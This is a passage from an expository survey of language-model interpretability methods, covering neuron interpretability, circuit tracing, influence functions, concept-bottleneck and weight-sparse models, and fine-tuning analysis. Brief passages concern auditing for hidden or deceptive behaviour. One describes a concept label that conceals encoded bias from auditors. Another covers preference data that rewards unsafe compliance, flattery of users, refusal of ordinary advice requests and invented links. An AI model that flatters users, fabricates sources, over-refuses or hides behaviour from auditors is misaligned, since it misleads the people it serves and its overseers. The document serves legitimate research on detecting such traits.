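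Adding a fixed vector also assumes that a straight line is a suitable path through the model's activations. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a straight line from Monday towards Thursday passes near the centre, where the activations match no particular day. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a recent shift towards methods that follow such curves. Developers also use steering to improve finished models, where changing behaviour usefully matters more than explaining its cause accurately.

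### Circuit tracing

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. Patching can test one component at a time, but finding how information moves from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin" takes many such tests. Circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study that prompt, estimates the connections together.

The method first replaces the feed-forward layers with a learned substitute made of sparse features, similar to those of an autoencoder. It then holds the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their values for one prompt, which makes the direct effect of each feature on later ones linear. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $j$, its contribution is

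$$c_{ij} = a_i\,w_{ij}$$

If a Texas feature had an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it would contribute 0.8 to that feature. Researchers remove the small contributions, group similar features and draw the rest as a graph. They then change the features in the original model to check whether the graph correctly predicts the effects.

The substitute doesn't reproduce the original layers perfectly, so the graph needs extra error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to "Dallas". Researchers can test the method on a computation they already understand, as Goodfire, an American interpretability company, did in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025).

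In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradient attribution to trace circuits through a model's own neurons. They found that feed-forward neurons were as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features. Using neurons avoids both the need for a learned substitute and the errors it introduces, but it is useful only if people can understand what the neurons do, which researchers had mostly doubted since 2020.

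### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number from the hidden state and adds a fixed vector in proportion to that number. The layer's contribution to the running sum is therefore

$$\Delta^{\text{feed-forward}} = \sum_j n_j v_j$$

where $n_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In many current models $n_j$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

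Early evidence suggested that most neurons could not be interpreted. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a person rated the interpretability of a one-layer model's neurons and autoencoder features on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. The same year, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

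Cammarata, now at Goodfire, reversed his position in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2–4%. He thinks that neurons group related things as they learn and that researchers mistook those groups for arbitrary mixtures. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

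The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls it a rough guide. It depends on how closely related two responses must be to count as one job, and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools caused some apparent exceptions. The Titanic neuron also activated where the next word was "boat", but the tool classed those cases as unrelated because it used only the preceding text. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

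Comparing 1.7% with 90% exaggerates the change, as the blogger thezvi points out, because the two figures come from different models and different measures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Because the model was the same as in 2023 and sampling error would be only about four percentage points either way, the increase reflects better tools, a looser standard or both.

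Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture, and that several of Cammarata's examples still looked mixed to him. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, since it also responds to the corner of a pool table and round shapes inhibit it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision of his essay clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

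Whether that counts as one job depends partly on how a job is defined. Shone and Dunlap offer a clearer test by asking what a neuron adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But this test does not show whether the situations that activate a neuron are related. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the text is simple to describe, but it would be hard to use the neuron to detect religious content.

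Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well a neuron's behaviour can be predicted rather than how many meanings it has. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised feed-forward blocks. AI agents ran experiments on the model's neurons and wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

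These results are better evidence than a count of roles, because a vague description would fail the simulation test. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a description that mentions Colorado will pick out a passage about Denver from random passages even if the neuron responds to mountains. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons had one causally important role or one that far outweighed the others, but they accept that some neurons do have mixed roles.

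They also report that only strong activations matter much. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised blocks raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this left a shared block, which processes every token, untouched. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although choosing the strongest across all layers together would reduce this to 12%.

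The same post measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
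| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3), but the number needed still rises because they have so many more. Even if every neuron had one clear function, fully explaining how Gemma 3 27B predicts one token would require covering hundreds of thousands of them. This is compatible with the 90% estimate, which concerns the meaning of each neuron. The group behind the post plans to test that estimate in a separate study.

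An average loss can also hide rare behaviour. If a model behaves deceptively on one token in 10,000, and removing weak activations raises the loss on that token by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. The choice of test texts therefore matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is most useful where a model does something unexpected. Nanda cautions in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron with a harmless description could still contribute to a harmful plan when it activates alongside others.

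Descriptions of individual neurons can be useful even while these questions remain open. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

### Decomposing the weights

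Neurons exist only in the feed-forward layers, so even a perfect description of every neuron would not explain how attention brings information about Dallas to the end of the prompt. Some Goodfire researchers are trying to interpret the model's weights, which determine what both the attention and feed-forward layers compute. After earlier work on making this approach practical for larger models, Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) in May 2026.

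Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $u_c$. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, and as few of them as possible should matter for any given input. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

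For the input $(1, 0)$, removing the second piece changes nothing. Two equal halves would also sum to the matrix, but both would matter for every input, so the method favors the first split. The method includes a causal test, since a piece counts as unused only if removing it leaves the model's output unchanged.

An autoencoder describes the states a model passes through, whereas this approach tries to describe the operations that turn one state into the next. In the days-of-the-week example, the rotation from one day to the next is such an operation. Researchers still have to interpret the pieces, and a label for a piece can be as vague or wrong as a label for a feature.

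Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect the approach to replace the others. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention and multidimensional features for the residual stream. He thinks the feed-forward layers are already fairly sparse and tractable.

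## Explanation methods in pre-training

Circuit tracing and similar methods explain how a trained model's weights produce an output, but not how the model acquired those weights. Some researchers therefore try to identify the training text that led to a particular behaviour. Others change the training so that the resulting model will be easier to interpret.

### Searching the training corpus

The simplest way to find which training text taught a model a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, is to search the corpus. OLMoTrace (2025) searches for passages that match the model's output word for word. BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, scores each passage by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight. Both methods are external because they use the training data but nothing from inside the model.

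A match shows only that the model could have learned the fact from that passage. The corpus may contain thousands of sentences about Warsaw, and the model might give the same answer if any one of them were removed. A word search can also miss a passage that expresses the same idea in different words. Outsiders often have no corpus to search, because major developers keep the sources of their training data secret, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026).

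### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. For a training example $z$ and a test text $z'$, the influence is

$$I(z, z') = -\,\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, so it describes how the loss curves around the current weights. The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a shift, which is larger where the loss is flatter, and the test gradient turns the shift into a change in the test loss. A negative influence means that the example helps the model predict the test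 text.

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows the calculation. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta = 3$. The gradient for the 6 is $2(3-6) = -6$ and the Hessian is 2, so giving the 6 more weight in the average moves $\theta$ at a rate of $-(-6)/2 = 3$. Removing the 6 lowers its weight from 1/3 to 0, so the estimated change in $\theta$ is $3 \times (-1/3) = -1$. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives $\theta = 1.5$, so the true change is −1.5.

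The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the number that the calculation is supposed to remove. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the error almost disappears in a large dataset. A second error comes from treating the test loss as a straight line. If the test number is 5, its gradient is −4 and the influence is −12, which predicts that removing the 6 will raise the test loss by 4, but the loss rises by 8.25.

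The formula has more serious problems with language models. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers rarely train language models that far. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) adds that the usual fixes for these problems change what the formula estimates. Even an exact answer might not be informative, because retraining with a different random seed can also change the result, and removing one of many documents that state the same fact may change nothing.

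The comparison covered three approximations, all of which use compressed gradients. GradSim ignores the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations between gradients. K-FAC treats each linear layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, K-FAC in its original form replaces about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ numbers with about 34 million.

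Results from large models have been mixed. In 2025, Ruis and colleagues applied a refinement of K-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. The same year, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving text that states a fact. Either the methods missed the text the models learned from, or the models learned partly from text that doesn't state the fact.

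### Checking influence by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that displayed some property, such as a grammatical construction or a link between two names. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences had probably made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

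The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. The share was at most 51% for questions like "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest.

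BM25 scored 100% on reflexives and matched the best influence method on the questions, but did worse on everything else. The test put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts because it ranked sentences by how much better they matched the correct statement than a false one. If the statements differ only in "France" and "Germany", a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that also mentions Paris. BM25 improved substantially when it searched with only the correct statement.

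Many of the influential sentences outside the removed set were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The results for facts are less convincing. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

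The retraining also suggests that many facts have no identifiable source. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 (20.5%) of the 3,221 facts that its corpus covered well enough. The filtered model failed on 261 of these but got about 400 right, even though the researchers had removed the sentences they found that linked the two names, and many that mentioned only one. The filter may have missed some wordings, and a model can guess some facts from related ones. In either case, a list of the documents that state a fact may leave out much of the text the model learned it from.

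These models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with a single random seed, and larger models may behave differently. Checking by retraining also takes a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar. Tracing fine-tuning data is more practical because the datasets are much smaller. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. This would matter if companies used attribution to decide which authors to pay.

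### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints show when an ability appears, but not which documents it came from. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They saved a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens, ran external benchmarks and measured the model's internal concepts.

During Steerling-8B's training, scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, rose smoothly and stayed near their peaks. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. This drop was hard to see in the loss, since the validation loss only levelled off. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, and the average share of hidden tokens rose from 20% to 80% during training. MMLU scores began to fall when this share reached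 about half.

The timing alone doesn't establish the cause, so the researchers continued training from the last checkpoint in two ways, each with 10 billion more tokens. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when the share of hidden tokens varied evenly, but fell to 28.0% with heavy masking. This is good evidence that too much masking caused the decline.

Among the internal measurements, the match between concepts and their associated words peaked in the first third of training, while the share of the output that passed through the concept module rose from 0.62 to 0.85 over the whole run. The developers had trained these concepts into the model, however, so the measurements provide little evidence about when features form in an ordinary model.

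Sindlinger and colleagues made a related comparison but trained a new model for each corpus size instead of saving checkpoints. Accuracy on words like "anymore" was 34% after 68 million tokens, 73% after 1.3 billion and 86% after 5.6 billion (chance is 50%). For reflexives, the models trained on less text had more direct examples among their most influential sentences. Models may therefore draw on more indirect evidence as they see more text.

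### Designing a model to be interpretable

The survey by Gao and colleagues groups interpretable designs into five families, which differ in what they constrain. Functional transparency builds the model from functions that people can inspect one at a time. The simplest example is an additive model:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Each $f_i$ depends on one input, so a researcher can plot it. But like LIME's linear model of the film review, these functions together can't represent "not" reversing the effect of "good". Adding a function for every pair of inputs solves this, but 100 inputs would require 4,950 extra functions.

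Concept alignment makes the model predict named concepts and then compute its answer from them. A strict version loses any information the concepts don't cover, so hybrid versions add a side channel for the rest. Representational decomposability instead separates a representation into parts that people can edit independently. The Backpack model, for example, gives each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predicts from a weighted sum of them, although some meanings may not be simple sums.

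Explicit modularisation divides the computation among experts. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models assign inputs to experts mainly to balance the workload, so designers who want interpretability make the experts simpler, use many more of them, or assign inputs by task or language. The last family, latent sparsity, pushes most weights or activations to zero and lets an organised structure develop during training.

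Gao and colleagues note that researchers had tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. Steerling-8B applies concept alignment at a much larger scale.

### How Steerling-8B uses concepts

Guide Labs needed concept labels for its training text before it could train the model. It used a language model to tag 44 million short passages and grouped the roughly 500 million resulting tags into 33,732 concepts, including subjects, narrow technical topics and tones. A trained classifier then labelled about 11 billion passages of the pre-training corpus.

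The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the matrix that produces the logits. It splits the final hidden state into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept has a direction and an activation between 0 and 1, and $\hat k$ is the sum of these directions weighted by their activations. $\hat u$ is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels, three times the number of named concepts. $\varepsilon$ is the remainder.

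Training minimises four losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The first is the usual loss for predicting text, here the hidden tokens. The second compares the named concepts with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the model computes the probability that the concept appears at least once among the passage's hidden tokens:

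$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 0.64, and the loss for that concept is about 0.45 if the passage has the label and 1.02 if it doesn't. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlations between the two groups. The developers also randomly dropped parts of $\varepsilon$ to make the model rely on it less. Early in training, they replaced the predicted named concepts with the correct labels, then gradually stopped doing so.

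Because the final matrix is linear, the score for a token $y$ splits into a contribution from each concept:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

$K_i$ and $U_j$ are the concepts' directions, and $W_y$ is the row of the final matrix for that token. If a Texas concept's direction added 2 to the score for "Austin" at full strength, an activation of 0.8 would add 1.6.

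To trace an output to the prompt, the system replaces an input token's embedding with the one that marks a hidden token, then moves back to the original in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. This is a better starting point than deleting a word from an ordinary model's prompt, because hidden tokens were common in Steerling-8B's training. But the steps in between use mixtures of the two embeddings, which never occurred in training.

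The system traces an output to training data by searching for passages with similar meaning. It compares the model's representation of the output with 11 billion stored vectors and returns the closest matches. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues state that they don't estimate causal influence. They also argue that such a search is meaningful if it measures similarity in the model's own representations. However, a separate embedding model produced the stored vectors, so the system has to translate between the two models' representations. A retrieved passage may help in checking a claim even if it didn't affect the output.

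### What the concepts cost

The table compares Steerling-8B's average benchmark scores with those of other open models. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned model, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
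| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, about six points more than Steerling-8B, but they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The three strongest instruction-tuned models score 18 to 22 points higher than Steerling-8B. None of these models is close to the current frontier. They also differ in data and architecture, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

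A scaling experiment isolates the effect better. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and models that fill in hidden tokens, each with and without the concept module, and fitted the lowest loss $L^*$ to the amount of computation $C$:

$$L^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha}$$

Adding concepts changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the others. Ten times as much computation would therefore reduce the loss by about 15% with concepts, compared with about 13% for next-token models and 11% for the others without concepts.

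The concept module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, because the concept list stays the same size as the model grows. The researchers acknowledge that this put the small models at a disadvantage that mostly disappears in larger ones. The result therefore doesn't show that concepts make models learn better, but it does support the researchers' main claim that the penalty for using them doesn't grow with scale.

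The listed compute budgets for models with concepts run from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 31, although the paper describes the experiment as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. One fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, which is close to the actual 2.72 for such a long extrapolation. The matched comparisons stop at the smaller budgets, so the increase in loss from concepts at Steerling-8B's scale is only an estimate.

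### Information that bypasses the named concepts

Guide Labs argues that explanations are faithful when training makes them part of the model's computation. Steerling-8B's logits split exactly into contributions from its concepts and the remainder $\varepsilon$, but this isn't enough to make an explanation faithful. Since $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave out, the three parts would still add up to $h$ if every concept were random.

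Information can bypass the named concepts through both $\varepsilon$ and the unnamed concepts. In a smaller trial, the researchers removed $\varepsilon$ altogether, and performance fell enough that they decided to keep it. To measure how much of the output goes through the concept module, they take the contributions to a token's score from the named concepts ($a$), the unnamed concepts ($b$) and the remainder ($c$), and compute

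$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |c|}$$

Steerling-8B scored 0.876 on this measure before instruction tuning and 0.893 after it. The measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it can be high even when the named ones contribute little. If the named concepts contributed 0.5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 3 and the remainder 0.5, the measure would be 0.875, although the named concepts accounted for only an eighth of the token's score. The measure can also be high when contributions cancel. If the named concepts contributed 5, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 0.91, although the token's net score would equal the remainder's contribution.

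Named concepts can carry hidden information too. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be correct, but its label would mislead an auditor looking for bias. Supplying the correct labels during training limits this problem because the model can't use those activations to store anything else. By the end of the second training stage, the model was using only its own predictions, as it must when people use it.

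Steering tests give further evidence that a built-in concept may not behave as its name suggests. When a concept's own direction was added to the pre-trained model's hidden state, roughly a third of concepts, typically less common ones, never became active in the concept module at any strength. Steering worked better after training specifically for it.

The concept module also explains only the last step. It can show that a Texas concept raised the score for "Austin", but not how the earlier layers got from "Dallas" to Texas. Guide Labs accepts this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. Steerling-8B's explanations are more faithful than a probe's in one respect, because its concepts are part of the calculation, but they can still be incomplete or mislabeled.

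### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's whole calculation readable by keeping most of its weights at zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace. The researchers worked out what each part did after training, without choosing the concepts in advance.

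They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, replacing all activations outside the circuit with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pre-training loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another records whether they are single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Across the tasks, keeping only the circuit preserved performance, while removing only the circuit severely reduced it.

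Another circuit made it possible to predict a failure. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should weaken this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake. Predicting an unexpected error in this way is stronger evidence of understanding than giving a feature a convincing label.

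These explanations cover much simpler behaviour than Steerling-8B's, and the researchers chose which circuits to study in detail partly because they looked simple. Each circuit took about a day of work. Replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and some parts of the circuits still had several roles. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, but not in ordinary models.

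The main obstacle to using weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. The OpenAI researchers also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

Researchers have begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with mappings between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change onto the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output a single quote after a double one. A similar change had a weaker effect in a second task. They suggest training sparse counterparts only for narrow, important behaviours such as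 deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than reproducing everything a frontier model can do.

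## Explanation methods in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its abilities, so researchers can compare the model's internals before and after. They can also examine the fine-tuning data in advance and try to stop the model from learning unwanted parts of it.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In three pairs, the second model had gone through online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it generates during training. In the fourth, the second model had instead gone through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), where a model learns from stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

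The researchers treated each attention or feed-forward block as a node, with a connection to every later block that uses its output. To estimate how much removing each connection would change the loss on the model's own answer, they used gradient attribution, which multiplies the earlier block's output by a gradient. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that both models solved with answers of similar length.

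Online reinforcement learning generally strengthened the connections and made their strengths vary more. When the researchers measured the first half of an average-length answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average strength rose by 13% in a DeepSeek model and 20% in a Mistral model. It fell by 1% in the Qwen model trained with DPO. There were exceptions, mostly when the researchers measured only the first few tokens.

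Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, arguing that a model that learns from its own varied answers has to use pathways that a fixed set of answers would leave unused. This is plausible, but the only pair that used DPO came from a different model family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the model. In addition, the measure multiplies an output by a gradient, so it can rise even if the activations are no larger.

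An internal comparison can also miss a change in behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering directions into the weights of five models and then trained the models further. Where the edit had removed refusals, supervised fine-tuning cancelled 69% of its effect on average, while reinforcement learning cancelled 2%. Yet further training reversed an average of 0.4% of the change to the weights. An engineer who checked only that the edit was still there would have wrongly concluded that the model still complied with every request.

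### Predicting what preference data will teach

A developer can't tell from average connection strengths which habits a model has picked up. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for those habits in the data before training. They used Dolci, an open collection of fine-tuning data from the Allen Institute for AI that includes about 260,000 preference pairs. Their model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO.

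The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on this model's activations and ran it on both answers in every pair. If a feature is active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, training should make the model express it more. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behavior, so the researchers combined features that tend to activate together into 814 groups, each representing something like religious text or refusals.

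For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, the score is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > \tau] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > \tau]\Big)$$

where $R_m$ is the set of features in the group, and $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active. The threshold $\tau$ is 1%. If a refusal group has four features, and one passes the threshold in the preferred answer and three in the rejected one, the score is $(1-3)/4 = -0.5$.

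A preference may apply to only some subjects, so the researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 topics and subtracted the average score outside each topic from the average inside it. This removes general differences, such as preferred answers being longer. They sorted the pairs by which features appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer people or models had preferred. Using that information would have built the preferences they were looking for into the topics.

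The prompt-based view, unlike the feature-based view above, starts with the prompt. It groups the features that appear in prompts, finds the pairs whose prompts express a given group most strongly, and compares the preferred answers to those prompts with the rejected ones. It can detect, for example, that the data reward refusals of ordinary requests for advice, which an overall count of refusals would not show.

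Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The feature-based predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2$ = 0.9). The prompt-based predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many prompt groups covered only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures apply to the kinds of question the model had trained on.

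The most serious finding was that Dolci contains pairs in which the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. As the researchers expected, DPO made the model less safe. Its average safety score fell from 0.849 to 0.758, and the share of harmful responses rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. Its compliance with harmless requests also rose, from 88.8% to 98.8%, so the model seems to have learned from the data to comply more in general, which the developers partly wanted.

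The prompt-based view revealed rarer behaviors. Some pairs rewarded flattering replies to people with speculative ideas about physics. Others rewarded questionable fan fiction, knowledge of which benchmark a question came from, or links (almost always invented) in answers about sensitive subjects.

### Four ways to block a trait

A developer who finds such a trait can intervene at four points. One is during training, when activation steering adds a vector for the trait to the model's hidden state. Because the model then already expresses the trait, the training examples do little to push its weights toward it. The developer removes the vector at deployment, which should also remove the trait.

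Inoculation prompting does the same with text. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The method is external, and the researchers applied it through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning interface.

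Data filtering removes the examples, or individual tokens, that teach the trait. It is external if it uses a text search or another language model to select what to remove, and internal if it uses a probe or an autoencoder feature.

Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly answer $y$ expresses the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In this study the score came from activations, which makes the method internal.

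Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and a flattery score of 1.5, while answer B has a reward of 1.6 and a flattery score of 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A's reward becomes $2.0 - 0.75 = 1.25$ and B's becomes $1.6 - 0.1 = 1.5$, so training now favours B, as it would for any $\lambda$ above about 0.31. The result depends on how accurately the score measures flattery. If A scored 1.5 because it congratulated a user who had solved a hard problem, the penalty would teach the model to withhold deserved praise.

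### Why the four methods are related

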